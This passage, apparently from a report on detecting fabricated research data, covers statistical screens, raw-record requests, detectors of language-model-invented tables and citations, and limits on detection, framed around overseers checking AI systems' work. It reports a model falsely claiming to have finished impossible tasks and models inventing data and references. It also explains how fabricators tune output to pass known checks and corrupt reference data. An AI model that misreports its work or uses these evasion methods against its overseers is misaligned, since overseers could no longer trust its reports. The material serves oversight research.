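A flag from the same test is much more likely to be right where bad outputs are common. In Hartgerink's first experiment, 52% of the sets were invented, so 95% of the test's flags would be right. On the impossible coding tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe, GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. If a test for false reports had the same error rates, 87% of its flags would be right.

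If a test flags 80% of fraudulent datasets and 5% of honest ones, a flag multiplies the odds of fraud by 80/5, or 16. At a base rate of 2%, the odds rise from 1 to 49 to 16 to 49, a probability of about 25%. A flag from a second, fully independent test of the same quality would raise the probability to 84%. But real tests are rarely independent, because an odd but honest dataset can fail several of them for the same reason. Hartgerink's combined tests never beat the best single test.

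Requiring every test to agree would also be a mistake, since invented data can look genuine in most respects. For the same reason, passing the tests doesn't prove that data are genuine, and 40 fraudulent papers in the table above raise no flag.

### The cost of a false accusation

Carlisle's screen of published trials marked 11 of the 934 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* as suspicious. According to CBS News, the journal contacted the authors and resolved ten of these within a week. Carlisle was wrong about five, and the other five contained terminology errors, which the journal corrected. The eleventh was PREDIMED, a trial of the Mediterranean diet with about 7,500 people in Spain. Its researchers had not assigned everyone to a diet at random, so the journal retracted the paper and published a corrected version.

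About half of the flags therefore led to a correction, but none led to a finding of fraud. W24's *What happens when researchers make mistakes* (2018) quotes the journal's editor, Jeffrey Drazen: "There's no fraud here as far as we can tell." A week is not long to rule out fraud, and the journal was checking its own papers. Still, Carlisle's p-value for PREDIMED was below 1 in 10²¹, so even an extreme p-value can have a cause other than invented data.

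Accusing someone publicly before such checks can do lasting harm. Imanishi-Kari spent about a decade under suspicion before an appeals panel cleared her. Mo and colleagues add that wrongly flagging a sound trial can delay useful evidence and waste reviewers' time. They want people to use screening tools to choose what to examine first, with no automatic verdicts, and they want the tools' error rates published. They worry most about signals based on an author's record or institution, because these can count against someone whose own work is sound.

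A false alarm about an AI system's work does less harm than one about a researcher's. Rerunning the task takes time and computing power but doesn't ruin anyone's career, so an overseer can use a looser threshold than a journal could. The overseer still needs enough time to follow up the flags, and when errors are rare, most of that time will go to checking sound work.

### Asking for the raw records

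In 2017 Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, began checking every randomised trial submitted to it. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) reports the results for 526 trials. He found false data in 67 (44%) of the 153 trials for which he had a spreadsheet of individual patients' data, but in only six (2%) of the other 373. He judged 40 (26%) of the trials with spreadsheets to be fatally flawed, or "zombies", compared with three (1%) of those without.

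This comparison exaggerates the benefit of raw records, because at first Carlisle asked for them only when a trial already looked suspicious. In early 2019, however, the journal began requesting them routinely from the countries that submitted the most trials. The change gives a fairer comparison:

| | February 2017 to March 2019 | March 2019 to March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials submitted | 314 | 212 |
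| Trials with raw records | 16 (5%) | 137 (65%) |
| False data found | 12 (4%) | 61 (29%) |
| Judged fatally flawed | 8 (3%) | 35 (17%) |

Carlisle was probably finding problems that he would previously have missed, since false data is unlikely to have become seven times more common within a year or so. Even after requests became routine, 59 of the 137 spreadsheets (43%) contained false data.

His own test of baseline averages would have missed most of these trials. Of the 73 with false data, 61 (84%) had a p-value above 0.01 on that test. A typical paper had about ten baseline numbers to check, while a typical spreadsheet had about 4,600 cells. He sorted and coloured the cells to find repeated values, and searched for copied sequences, impossible numbers and averages that didn't match the paper.

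Carlisle had edited one trial's paper through five revisions, and the journal had published it, before he saw the patient records. When he sorted the spreadsheet's 536 rows and 91 columns by the patients' age, height and weight, he found several copied blocks. The analysis took him more than 24 hours. In another trial, he noticed only at the fourth revision that the same sequences of numbers recurred within one treatment group. That trial's authors said that an uncredited medical student had made the data up.

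Summary numbers can occasionally be just as damning. One paper without a spreadsheet reported 32 counts of patients, all of them even. If odd and even counts are equally likely, the chance of this is about 1 in 4 billion. Duplicating every patient's record once would produce this pattern.

Carlisle's figures are one person's judgement. He knew who had written each trial and where, and admits he was quicker to distrust authors who had submitted bad data before. His "false" category includes innocent mistakes, and the journal published two such trials after the authors corrected them. Mo and colleagues describe the 26% he called "zombie" trials as fabricated, but he also used the term for trials that incompetence had ruined.

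A request for records can be informative even before anyone analyses them. In *No raw data, no science* (2020), Miyakawa explains that he made the 41 requests described at the start while handling 180 manuscripts as editor of *Molecular Brain*. He asked for data when, for example, the effects were huge or the error bars were too short for such small samples. Authors withdrew 21 of the 41 manuscripts, he rejected 19, and the journal published one. Of the 19 he rejected, nine came with only part of the data or none, and in seven the data didn't match the results. He also found duplicated or improperly spliced images in two cases.

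Some of the authors who withdrew may have had genuine data and preferred a less demanding journal. Miyakawa had also asked for exact p-values and corrections for multiple tests, which may have deterred some of them. Because he didn't ask for data from the other 139 manuscripts, nobody knows how many of those authors would have withdrawn. We therefore can't infer from the requests how common fraud was, but they did stop the journal from publishing 40 papers whose authors had not shown adequate data.

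Other journals published 14 of the 40 papers. Twelve of those appeared in journals that require or recommend sharing data with readers, so Miyakawa wrote to the authors and asked again. Ten didn't reply, one refused, and one sent data for a single sample per condition when there should have been six. Hujoel and Hujoel cite a similar result from a survey of 619 published anaesthesia trials, in which only about 4% of authors provided patient data on request.

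A checker has much more leverage before publication, while the author still needs the journal to accept the paper. From March 2020, *Molecular Brain* required authors to deposit their data as a condition of publication, with exceptions for legal and ethical reasons. *Anaesthesia* later widened its own data requests. For nine months from June 2023, its editors asked for patient data and analysis code for every randomised trial they sent to peer review, whether or not anything looked wrong (*Ask, and it shall be given you*).

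## Detecting tables and data invented by language models

A language model can invent a research paper, including its tables of results, without running any experiments. *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) tested whether such tables contain traces of their fabrication. The experiment matters for weak overseers because it used GPT-2, a 2019 model far too weak to write such papers itself, to examine the tables.

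### Measuring how surprising a table is

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that could come next in a text. A checker can give the model a finished text and see how probable it found each token that actually appeared. Perplexity summarises the result. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Higher perplexity means the text was harder for the model to predict.

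The perplexity of a whole table is hard to interpret, because an unusual dataset name raises it in honest papers too. Huang and colleagues therefore made two versions of each table. One keeps the title, headings and row labels but replaces every number with a placeholder. The other keeps only the numbers and separates their digits, so 12.34 becomes "1 2 . 3 4". The observer, the model that does the scoring, calculates a perplexity for each version. If d is the perplexity of the digits minus the perplexity of the wording, then

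mismatch score = sign(d) × ln(1 + |d|).

If the perplexity is 80 for the digits and 30 for the wording, the difference d is 50 and the score is 3.9. The logarithm keeps a few extreme tables from dominating.

In a real paper, a table's headings and numbers come from the same experiment. A language model can borrow convincing headings from published work, but it has to make up the numbers. Huang and colleagues therefore expected invented tables to combine ordinary wording with surprising digits.

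### Testing the detector

The genuine examples were 1,012 human-written papers on experiments in natural language processing. All had appeared online within the month before the team collected them, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. To produce the invented papers, a program grouped recent papers by topic, gave GPT-4o the abstracts from one group, and asked it to find a gap in the research and write a complete paper about filling it, including results. This gave 976 usable papers. A separate set contained 197 papers by the newer GPT-5.2 and 203 human ones. Both models are now well behind the best available.

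Three doctoral students in computer science first tried to sort 25 invented tables from 25 real ones, seeing each table by itself, and scored an AUROC of 0.66. The detector had an easier task because it combined all the tables in a paper and was trained on 1,490 labelled papers. Besides the perplexities, it used each table's layout and simple patterns in the numbers.

| Features used, with GPT-2 as observer | Author of the invented papers | AUROC | Invented papers caught | Human papers flagged |
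|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexities and mismatch score | GPT-4o | 0.884 | 37.4% | 7.4% |
| Perplexities and mismatch score | GPT-5.2 | 0.855 | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| All features | GPT-4o | 0.987 | 93.3% | 5.4% |
| All features | GPT-5.2 | 0.883 | 21.8% | 5.4% |

The best detector caught about 182 of 195 GPT-4o papers but only 43 of 197 GPT-5.2 papers. Its AUROC fell much less because most GPT-5.2 papers looked more suspicious than a typical human paper, though few looked more suspicious than 95% of human papers. At these rates, if GPT-5.2 had invented 2% of papers, only about one flag in 13 would be correct.

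The threshold is also unreliable. The team set it using 51 human papers, so two or three of them determined where the top 5% began. When the team ran the detector on 1,469 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, it flagged 17. The false positive rate measured on recent preprints was 5.4%, which should have produced about 79 flags even if every paper was genuine. That rate evidently doesn't carry over to published conference papers, and on another set of papers the detector could flag more genuine work than expected.

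Stronger observers gave no clear advantage. Using only perplexities and the mismatch score, GPT-2 caught 17% of the GPT-5.2 papers, compared with 10% for a version of Llama 3 and 3% for a version of Qwen3, at broadly similar false positive rates. Another comparison varied both the observer and the model whose inventions the detector trained on. The AUROC for GPT-5.2 papers ranged from 0.64 to 0.94, and there was no simple rule for choosing a good pair. The false positive rates in that comparison are all multiples of 1/47, which suggests it used only 47 human papers.

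### Tidy numbers in small tables

Huang and colleagues present the mismatch score as their central discovery, but their own results don't support this. They also tested each group of features separately on the GPT-4o papers:

| Features used | AUROC | Invented papers caught | Human papers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch score alone | 0.637 | 14.4% | 4.4% |
| Perplexity of the wording alone | 0.850 | 18.5% | 6.4% |
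| Perplexity of the digits alone | 0.890 | 25.6% | 3.9% |
| Patterns in the numbers, without a language model | 0.950 | 70.3% | 5.4% |
| Table layout alone | 0.963 | 85.1% | 4.9% |

A program that uses only layout features, such as the number of rows and columns, can do almost as well as the full detector while ignoring every word and number. The wording was also much more revealing than the mismatch score, even though, in theory, wording is the part a model imitates well.

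Perplexity does cope better with a fabricating model the detector wasn't trained on. With the same simple classifier, adding layout and number patterns to perplexity reduced the share of GPT-5.2 papers caught from 17% to 6%. The detector had apparently learned GPT-4o's layout patterns, which differed from GPT-5.2's.

The patterns in the numbers are easy to understand:

| Average per table | Human papers | GPT-4o papers |
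|---|---|---|
| Share of the numbers equal to the most common one | 11% | 20% |
| Columns that only rise or only fall | 19% | 42% |
| Rows where one number is the difference between two others | 50% | 24% |
| Decimal places | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Huang and colleagues interpret these differences as signs that the experiments were never run. Invented numbers repeat and form tidy progressions. Real tables more often include a number that is the meaningful difference between two others, such as a gain of 2.3 listed beside an old score of 71.2 and a new score of 73.5. Tables vary so much that none of these signs is strong evidence about a single table.

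The three signs may also depend on a table's size. One GPT-4o table has only two rows, each with two numbers. The baseline system scores 0.72 and uses 1.2 million tokens, while the "Proposed Framework" scores 0.83 and uses 0.9 million. This table would show all three signs even if its numbers had all been measured, because a column of two different numbers always rises or falls, each of four different numbers makes up 25% of the table, and a row of two numbers can't contain the difference between two others. A column of six random numbers rises or falls throughout only once in 360 cases, so large tables seldom look tidy by accident. Comparing real and invented tables of the same size would show how much of the difference between them isn't due to size.

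GPT-5.2 produced a more convincing example, with four systems tested on four tasks and an average for each system. All four averages are correct, so an arithmetic check would find no errors. The numbers in every column rise steadily from the first system to the last, but honest researchers also often list their systems from worst to best.

### Invented results or machine writing?

The design has a more serious weakness, because every invented table came from a language model and every genuine one from a human-written paper:

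| | Results from real experiments | Invented results |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 1,012 papers | none |
| Written by a language model | none | 976 papers |

A detector that recognised only GPT-4o's style would get the same scores as one that recognised invented results. Detection worked even from layout alone, which suggests that it relied largely on style. The difference matters to someone overseeing an AI system, who already knows that a machine wrote the paper and needs to know whether the experiments happened.

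The missing control group is machine-written papers about experiments that were actually run. If the detector flagged those as often as papers with invented results, it would be detecting machine authorship. A stricter test would use two versions of each table, one with the measured results and one with only the numbers replaced by a model's inventions. Since the wording and layout would be identical, any difference in how the detector scored them would have to come from the numbers.

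In the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, nine AI agents each worked on 15 research problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science, and the organisers published the agents' papers and working files. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) used those files to trace individual numbers. Of the 211 reported results they checked by hand, 158 matched the right source, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to something else, and only 6 were missing. Even those 6 may not be invented, since an agent can calculate a number without saving it.

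Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real values in the wrong place. The share is 81% after adjusting for how the team picked the sample. One paper gave its proposed method a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only matching record was a running time of 1.57 seconds. Tests for invented numbers would probably miss most such errors, because a misplaced measurement still has the digits and noise of real data.

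The files offer a better check, but simply searching them for the reported number accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also counts the words shared by the sentence in the paper and the label in the file. It then repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers and certifies the original only if it matches better than all of them. It certified 85 results, of which 78 were properly supported.

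Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human checkers, accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the word-counting program accepted 7. But the program certifies only about a third of the results that are properly supported. Most of the results it does not certify are also properly supported, so an overseer has to treat them as unchecked rather than false.

### Measurements that obey Ohm's law too well

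Raw measurements may give more evidence of fabrication than a small table of results does. *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) compared readings from a real short circuit with readings that GPT-5.2 invented by writing a program to simulate one.

Under Ohm's law, resistance equals voltage divided by current. Instruments are slightly noisy, so a separately measured resistance should differ a little from that ratio. In the laboratory data, the typical difference was 5.78 × 10⁻³ ohms. In the invented data it was 5.31 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, about 100 trillion times smaller. Like Mendel's pea data, the invented data fit the theory too closely, because GPT-5.2's program had calculated the resistance by dividing the other two columns, leaving only the computer's rounding error.

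Statistics alone would not have exposed this. A program could discover that one column is exactly the ratio of two others, but ordinary spreadsheets often contain calculated columns. The checker has to know Ohm's law and know that someone supposedly measured the resistance separately, because an honest researcher who calculated it would get the same tiny differences from the ratio. Kimuya and colleagues call the column "computed resistance", so it is unclear why the laboratory values deviate from the ratio at all.

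Comparing the invented data with real readings revealed other signs, without relying on any physical law. In the laboratory data, the correlation between successive voltage readings was about 0.47, because sensors and circuits take time to respond. In the invented data, it was about 0.05. When GPT-5.2 received the full laboratory procedure, it produced currents with far too many extreme values. Their excess kurtosis, a measure of how prevalent extreme values are, was 65.4, compared with 0 for a bell curve.

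Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models cannot generate valid data for experiments unlike those in their training. They tested only one circuit and one model, which is weak evidence for so broad a claim, and their paper contains careless errors. They date their version of GPT-5.2 to March 2024, more than a year before OpenAI released GPT-5, and they describe a 16-fold difference in power as three orders of magnitude. One more line of code could also remove the Ohm's-law trace by adding separate noise to the resistance. Similarly, a model can revise an invented medical dataset until it passes known checks.

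### References that do not exist

Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist, giving them believable authors, titles and journals. A clerk with a library catalogue can catch these references without knowing any physics or statistics.

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of references in 40 areas of computer science. The share of invalid references ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for a Tencent model. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and demanding a fixed number of references probably made them more likely to invent some.

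The team then searched for the references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. A program looked up each title in academic databases and on the web, and flagged it if the closest match was less than 90% similar. It flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references, and 16 assistants spent about a month checking them:

| Result of the check | References |
|---|---|
| Real but hard to find | 1,301 |
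| Websites and other non-academic sources | 490 |
| No trace of the cited work | 603 |
| Real work with seriously wrong details | 136 |

The program wrongly flagged fewer than one reference in 1,000, but invalid references are so rare that about 71% of its flags were false alarms.

People create bad references too. One paper's title appeared incorrectly in 16 others, apparently because a website's "cite" button supplied the wrong title. A security paper from 2022, before ChatGPT came out, cites a conference paper that is not in that conference's proceedings. A reference that can't be found is good evidence that nobody checked the source, but it doesn't prove that a language model wrote the reference, let alone that the citing paper's results are false.

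Looking up the title also worked much better than asking a language model to judge the reference. Xu and colleagues gave each of the 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references to judge. The models were right only 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. The team turned on online search through an outside service, which may not have given the models their full search tools.

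Several newer counts show that the problem is growing. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites Sakai and colleagues' audit of 17,842 papers from language-processing conferences. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a larger study in *The Lancet*, in which Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers.

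| Papers examined | Earlier share with a bad reference | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| AI and security (Xu and colleagues) | 0.89% (2020–2024 average) | 1.61% (2025) |
| Language processing (Sakai and colleagues) | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
| Biomedicine (Topaz and colleagues) | 0.04% (2023) | 0.36% (early 2026) |

The rows aren't directly comparable, partly because Xu and colleagues also count real papers with seriously wrong details. The increase also appears at individual conferences. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

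In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and measured how often the search failed. Some failures are inevitable because databases have gaps and software misreads titles, but the failure rate was fairly stable until late 2022. The team used those earlier years as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025, extrapolating the trend past August, when the data end. The method can't identify which individual references are invented, but it doesn't count ordinary search failures as fabrication.

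Few people seem to run even this simple check. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the invented references submitted to the preprint site arXiv got past its moderators. When biology preprints were later published in journals, 85% of the references the team could not find remained. The check would also miss a real paper that doesn't support the claim it is cited for. A fabricator can run the same search before submitting and replace every reference that fails.

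## Fabricators who know the tests

Fabricators can easily test invented data and keep changing the numbers until the data pass. This used to take statistical skill and patience, but a language model can now do most of the testing and adjusting.

### Twelve datasets, then twelve better ones

Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) measured how much knowing the tests helps a fabricator, in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*. They had GPT-4o invent data for three fictional studies, each comparing two treatments for an eye disease. Its 12 datasets failed 103 of 304 forensic checks (34%). The team then gave a customised version of GPT-4o detailed instructions based on those failures. This version's 12 datasets failed only 14 of 304 checks (4.6%), and four of them passed as authentic.

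Many of the flaws in the first 12 datasets were visible without statistics. Patients' names didn't match their sex, first visits fell on weekends, and some ages were miscalculated. Other flaws were ones that fraud investigators look for, such as repetitive last digits, oddly shaped distributions and correlations below 0.1 between the study's measurements. After the refinement, the team still found suspicious distribution shapes or other problems in eight of the 12 datasets.

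If every check had been a significance test with a 5% threshold, honest data would have failed about 15 of the 304, which is about as many as the refined data failed. But some of the checks should almost never fail on real patients, so the refined data weren't necessarily as clean as honest data.

The experiment also favoured the fabricator, because the team graded the refined datasets with the same kinds of check it had used to improve them. A test that the instructions didn't cover might have caught some of the four that passed. But a current model would probably need less help than GPT-4o did.

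Matching the style of genuine work can have a similar effect on detectors of invented text. MedHallu is a collection of genuine and fabricated answers to medical questions. A program that only counted words and word pairs identified the fabricated answers with 88% accuracy, and one that used only style, such as sentence length and punctuation, reached 80%. *MedFabric* (2026) used a language model to rewrite answers so that genuine and fabricated ones had the same style. Similar programs then did little better than guessing, and the best result for style alone was 56%. The earlier programs had relied on differences in style, which may also explain much of Huang and colleagues' success with invented tables.

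### Correct first digits, invented remainders

Customs fraud is an example of how a checker can respond. Importers pay duty on the value they declare, so a dishonest one has a reason to declare too little. Customs analysts sometimes test whether the first digits of a trader's declarations follow Benford's law, and a trader who knows this can choose values that pass the test. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues, 2025) describes this behaviour with a "manipulated-Benford" model.

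The model first moves the decimal point so that every value lies between 1 and 10. A declaration of €3,470 becomes 3.47, with a first digit of 3 and a remainder of 0.47. The trader chooses first digits in exactly the proportions that Benford's law predicts and invents the remainders separately, so a first-digit test can't detect the fabrication.

Benford's law applies to all of a number's digits, so it also constrains the remainder after the first digit. Genuine values that start with 1 are more likely to be close to 1.1 than to 1.9, and they average 1.443. A trader who spreads the remainders evenly between 0 and 1 gets an average of 1.5.

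A property called sum-invariance turns this into a test. Multiply the share of values that start with a given digit by the average of those values (after moving the decimal point). Under Benford's law, the result is the same for every first digit, because small first digits are common and large ones are rare, and the two effects exactly cancel. The law gives a value u a probability density of log10(e)/u, so the contribution of first digit d is

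∫ u × (log10(e)/u) du, from d to d + 1, which equals log10(e), or about 0.434.

Evenly spread remainders break this rule, mainly for values that start with 1:

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average value, genuine | 1.443 | 2.466 | 3.476 | 5.485 | 9.491 |
| Average value, invented | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| Contribution, genuine | 0.434 | 0.434 | 0.434 | 0.434 | 0.434 |
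| Contribution, invented | 0.452 | 0.440 | 0.437 | 0.435 | 0.435 |

The trace is faint. About 150 of 500 declarations start with 1, and the average of 150 such values typically varies by about 0.023 by chance. The difference between 1.443 and 1.5 is only about 2.4 times that variation.

Barabesi and colleagues built several tests that concentrate on the remainders, and combined two of them. They then simulated traders who follow the manipulated-Benford model. With each test set to flag 1% of honest traders, it caught these shares of the dishonest ones:

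| Number of declarations | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-digit test | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Sum-invariance test | 7% | 23% | 62% |
| New combined test | 20% | 56% | 90% |
| New combined test, more realistic remainders | 3% | 8% | 18% |

The first three rows use evenly spread remainders. In the last row, the remainders come from a skewed distribution that resembles Benford's law more closely, and the new test misses most of the fakes even with 1,000 declarations. A trader could make even more convincing fakes by taking the remainders from numbers that follow Benford's law. The only flaw left would be that the remainder doesn't depend on the first digit, and that dependence is weak even in genuine data, where the correlation is about 0.056.

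Barabesi and colleagues also tried the tests on two traders whom investigators in an EU country had been examining:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct values | 290 | 2,298 |
| p-value of the first-digit test | about 0.6 | 0.58 |
| p-value of the new combined test | below 0.01 | 0.004 |

Both traders would have passed an ordinary first-digit test. The evidence against Operator A is stronger, because one of the new tests gave a p-value below 0.0001 and A's trade met the conditions under which Benford's law should hold. Operator B dealt in too few kinds of goods for the law to be a reliable guide, so although B's first digits matched it oddly well, there was no particular reason to expect B's remainders to follow it. The researchers left it to the authorities to find out whether either trader had manipulated anything.

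Ordinary rounding can also cause false alarms. If an honest trader's values have only two significant digits, the combined test flags practically every set of 500 values, but with three digits the false positive rate is about 2%. Barabesi and colleagues therefore compared the two traders with simulated honest values rounded in the same way.

### What no test can detect

A statistical test can catch the trader only if the invented numbers differ from genuine ones in some way. If a fabricator can draw outputs from exactly the same distribution as genuine ones, no such test of those outputs can do better than guessing.

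In general, the total variation distance (TV) between the genuine and invented distributions limits how well any test can tell them apart. TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each possible output. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. No test's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by more than the TV. With a TV of 0.1, a test that flags 1% of genuine outputs can catch at most 11% of invented ones.

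There is a similar limit for the AUROC, which Sadasivan and colleagues proved for detectors of machine-written text in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023). *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024), a survey of such detectors, gives it as

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

A detector's AUROC can be at most 0.595 when the total variation distance is 0.1, and reaching 0.9 requires a distance of at least 0.55. The proof doesn't depend on the outputs being text, so it also applies to tables and patient records.

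Imitating real data perfectly may not give a fabricator the result they want. Suppose a fabricator could generate exactly the data that a real drug trial would have produced. If the drug doesn't work, the invented data would usually show that. To report a benefit, the fabricator has to depart from what the real trial would have found. This may be why exaggerated effects were one of the better traces in the psychologists' experiments.

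The checker doesn't know what the real trial would have found, which is the reason for running it. The checker has only a reference distribution from similar trials of other drugs, some of which worked. A false but moderate benefit falls well within that distribution, and a skilled enough fabricator can make everything else about the data look normal.

### How many records a faint trace needs

Fabricators rarely have a perfect copy of the genuine distribution. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues, in reply to the Sadasivan result, that any remaining difference becomes detectable with enough independent samples. For example, one toss hardly distinguishes a fair coin from one that lands heads 57% of the time, but a thousand tosses do.

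Statisticians measure the difference per record with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. If p is the probability of an outcome in genuine data and q its probability in invented data, then

D = the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible outcomes.

For the fair coin and the 57% coin, D = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.57) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.43), or about 0.01. The best possible test calculates how much more likely the whole dataset is under one distribution than under the other. With n independent records and a fixed false positive rate, the chance that this test misses a fake falls roughly as exp(−nD) when n is large. For D = 0.01 and 300 records, that is exp(−3), or about 5%.

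The formula is too optimistic for small datasets, because it describes how fast misses become rarer as records accumulate, not how rare they already are. With 300 records and D = 0.01, a checker can miss only 5% of fakes by wrongly flagging about a fifth of honest datasets. For faint traces, a better estimate is

n = (a + b)² / (2D),

where a and b are the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to the false positive rate and the miss rate. For D = 0.01 and a 5% miss rate, this gives:

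| Honest datasets wrongly flagged | Records needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 540 |
| 1% | 790 |
| 0.1% | 1,120 |

The customs simulations agree with this estimate. For fakes with correct first digits and evenly spread remainders, D is about 0.008. At 500 declarations and a 1% false positive rate, the estimate implies that the best possible test would catch about 70% of the fakes. The best of the new tests caught 61%. The simple exp(−nD) formula predicts 98%.

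Some human habits leave much fainter traces. The people who made up coin tosses for Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan switched between heads and tails only slightly too often, so D is about 0.0014 per chance to switch. A checker would need about 3,800 chances to keep both error rates at 5%, about 11 times as many as each person supplied.

Mixing real and invented records makes detection harder still. If a tenth of the records are fake and the checker can't tell which, D falls to about a hundredth of its previous value, because D depends on the square of the fake share. The 540 records in the table become 54,000, more than nearly any medical trial has. These tests are therefore much less likely to catch someone who alters a few patients' results than someone who invents the whole trial.

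### Knowing what is normal

All these calculations assume that the checker knows how genuine data are distributed. A customs office can sometimes use Benford's law, which gives an exact probability for each digit. No such law exists for the results of a new kind of experiment, and a weak overseer usually knows less about what those results should look like than the stronger system that produced them.

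The checker can estimate the reference distribution from genuine examples, but the estimate will contain errors. Comparing 540 suspect records with 540 genuine ones is about as informative as comparing 270 suspect records with the exact distribution. Barni and Tondi (2013), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data*, modeled this problem as a game between a checker and a forger. They proved that the forger does better when both sides know the genuine distribution only from samples than when both know it exactly.

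A wrong reference distribution causes more trouble than a noisy one. Suppose an overseer uses results from easy tasks to judge work on hard ones, and honest results on the two kinds of task differ by D = 0.01. With 540 records, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% will flag honest work on hard tasks about 95% of the time. Collecting more records makes this worse, because the test becomes more likely to detect a difference that has nothing to do with fabrication.

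A forger may also be able to corrupt the examples the checker learns from. *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* (2017) analyses a version of the game in which the forger adds fake samples to the checker's reference data or replaces genuine ones with fakes. If 30% of the reference examples are fakes of the same kind, the apparent D falls by about half, so the checker needs about twice as many records. The reference data could also be corrupted unintentionally, if a checker uses published papers and many of them are fabricated.

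Some forgers alter real data instead of inventing new ones, and they face a different limit. In *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, Barni and Tondi (2014) assume that the forger can change each record by only so much on average. They calculate how much change the forger needs to make one source look like another. Suppose patients rate their pain from 1 to 3 after treatment:

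| Pain score | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real results | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Results the forger wants to imitate | 30% | 40% | 30% |

The smallest change that turns the first row into the second is to lower the scores of 20% of patients from 3 to 2 and those of another 10% from 2 to 1. This changes the scores by an average of 0.3 points per patient, which Barni and Tondi call the security margin. If the forger can change the scores by less than this, the checker's error rates fall towards zero as the number of patients grows, but if the forger can change them by more, the checker can't reliably detect the forgery with any number of patients. The result covers checkers who look only at how often each value occurs, so a forger who fixes the pain scores might still spoil their correlation with something else, such as the dose of painkillers.

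### Is the checker bound to lose?

In *Scientific slop*, the lawyer and biologist Greenbaum (2026) writes that fraud investigators are "in an arms race [they are] structurally positioned to lose". A fabricator can generate plausible data cheaply, but checking the data is slow and expensive and may require raw files, instruments or biological samples. Greenbaum expects tests for odd digits or suspiciously clean data to work poorly against AI systems that add realistic noise. Mo and colleagues are less pessimistic, but they also expect any single kind of check to become less effective as fabricators adapt to it.

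Greenbaum's argument, which is not backed by measurements, is most convincing for tests that use only the submitted numbers. Taloni and colleagues' experiment supports it, since one round of instructions removed most of the flaws. But the fabricator in that experiment knew which checks to expect, and the checkers had only the datasets. In practice, checkers can often use tests the fabricator doesn't expect, get information beyond the dataset, or do both.

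**Keeping tests secret.** The psychologists in Hartgerink's experiments knew that their data would face statistical tests but not which ones, and the similarity of their standard deviations still exposed many of them. Secrecy can help, but it has drawbacks. Outsiders can't measure a secret test's false positive rate, and an accused researcher can't challenge the test. The appeals panel in the Imanishi-Kari case found the flaws in the government's digit analysis only because the government had to present it. A test also stops being secret once someone uses it in a public accusation.

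These drawbacks are smaller for an overseer who uses flags only to decide which of an AI system's results to rerun. The overseer doesn't have to justify a rerun to anyone, and can measure the test's error rates privately. However, a secret test catches only flaws that the fabricator didn't think to fix. A fabricator that copies the genuine distribution well enough will pass even tests it doesn't know about.

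Asking for more variables makes fabrication harder, because every extra column gives the fabricator more relationships to get right. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) tested this with newer models, although they wanted to create stand-in data for research, not to deceive. They gave three models the average, spread and range of nine measurements from 1,000 real patients with hip fractures, along with the shares of patients in three categories. They didn't reveal any correlations but asked for clinically plausible ones. Each model then generated 1,000 patients.

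| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the averages, in SDs | 0.164 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| Typical error in the 36 correlations | 0.090 | 0.113 | 0.105 |
| Largest error in a correlation | 0.411 | 0.713 | 0.262 |

Gemini reproduced the averages almost perfectly. Its worst error in a correlation was smaller than the other two's, but its typical error was about the same. In the real data, patients who stayed longer tended to receive more rehabilitation, with a correlation of 0.73. In the Claude data the correlation was 0.02, and 24 of the 1,000 patients had received more rehabilitation than could fit into their stay, even at a generous daily maximum.

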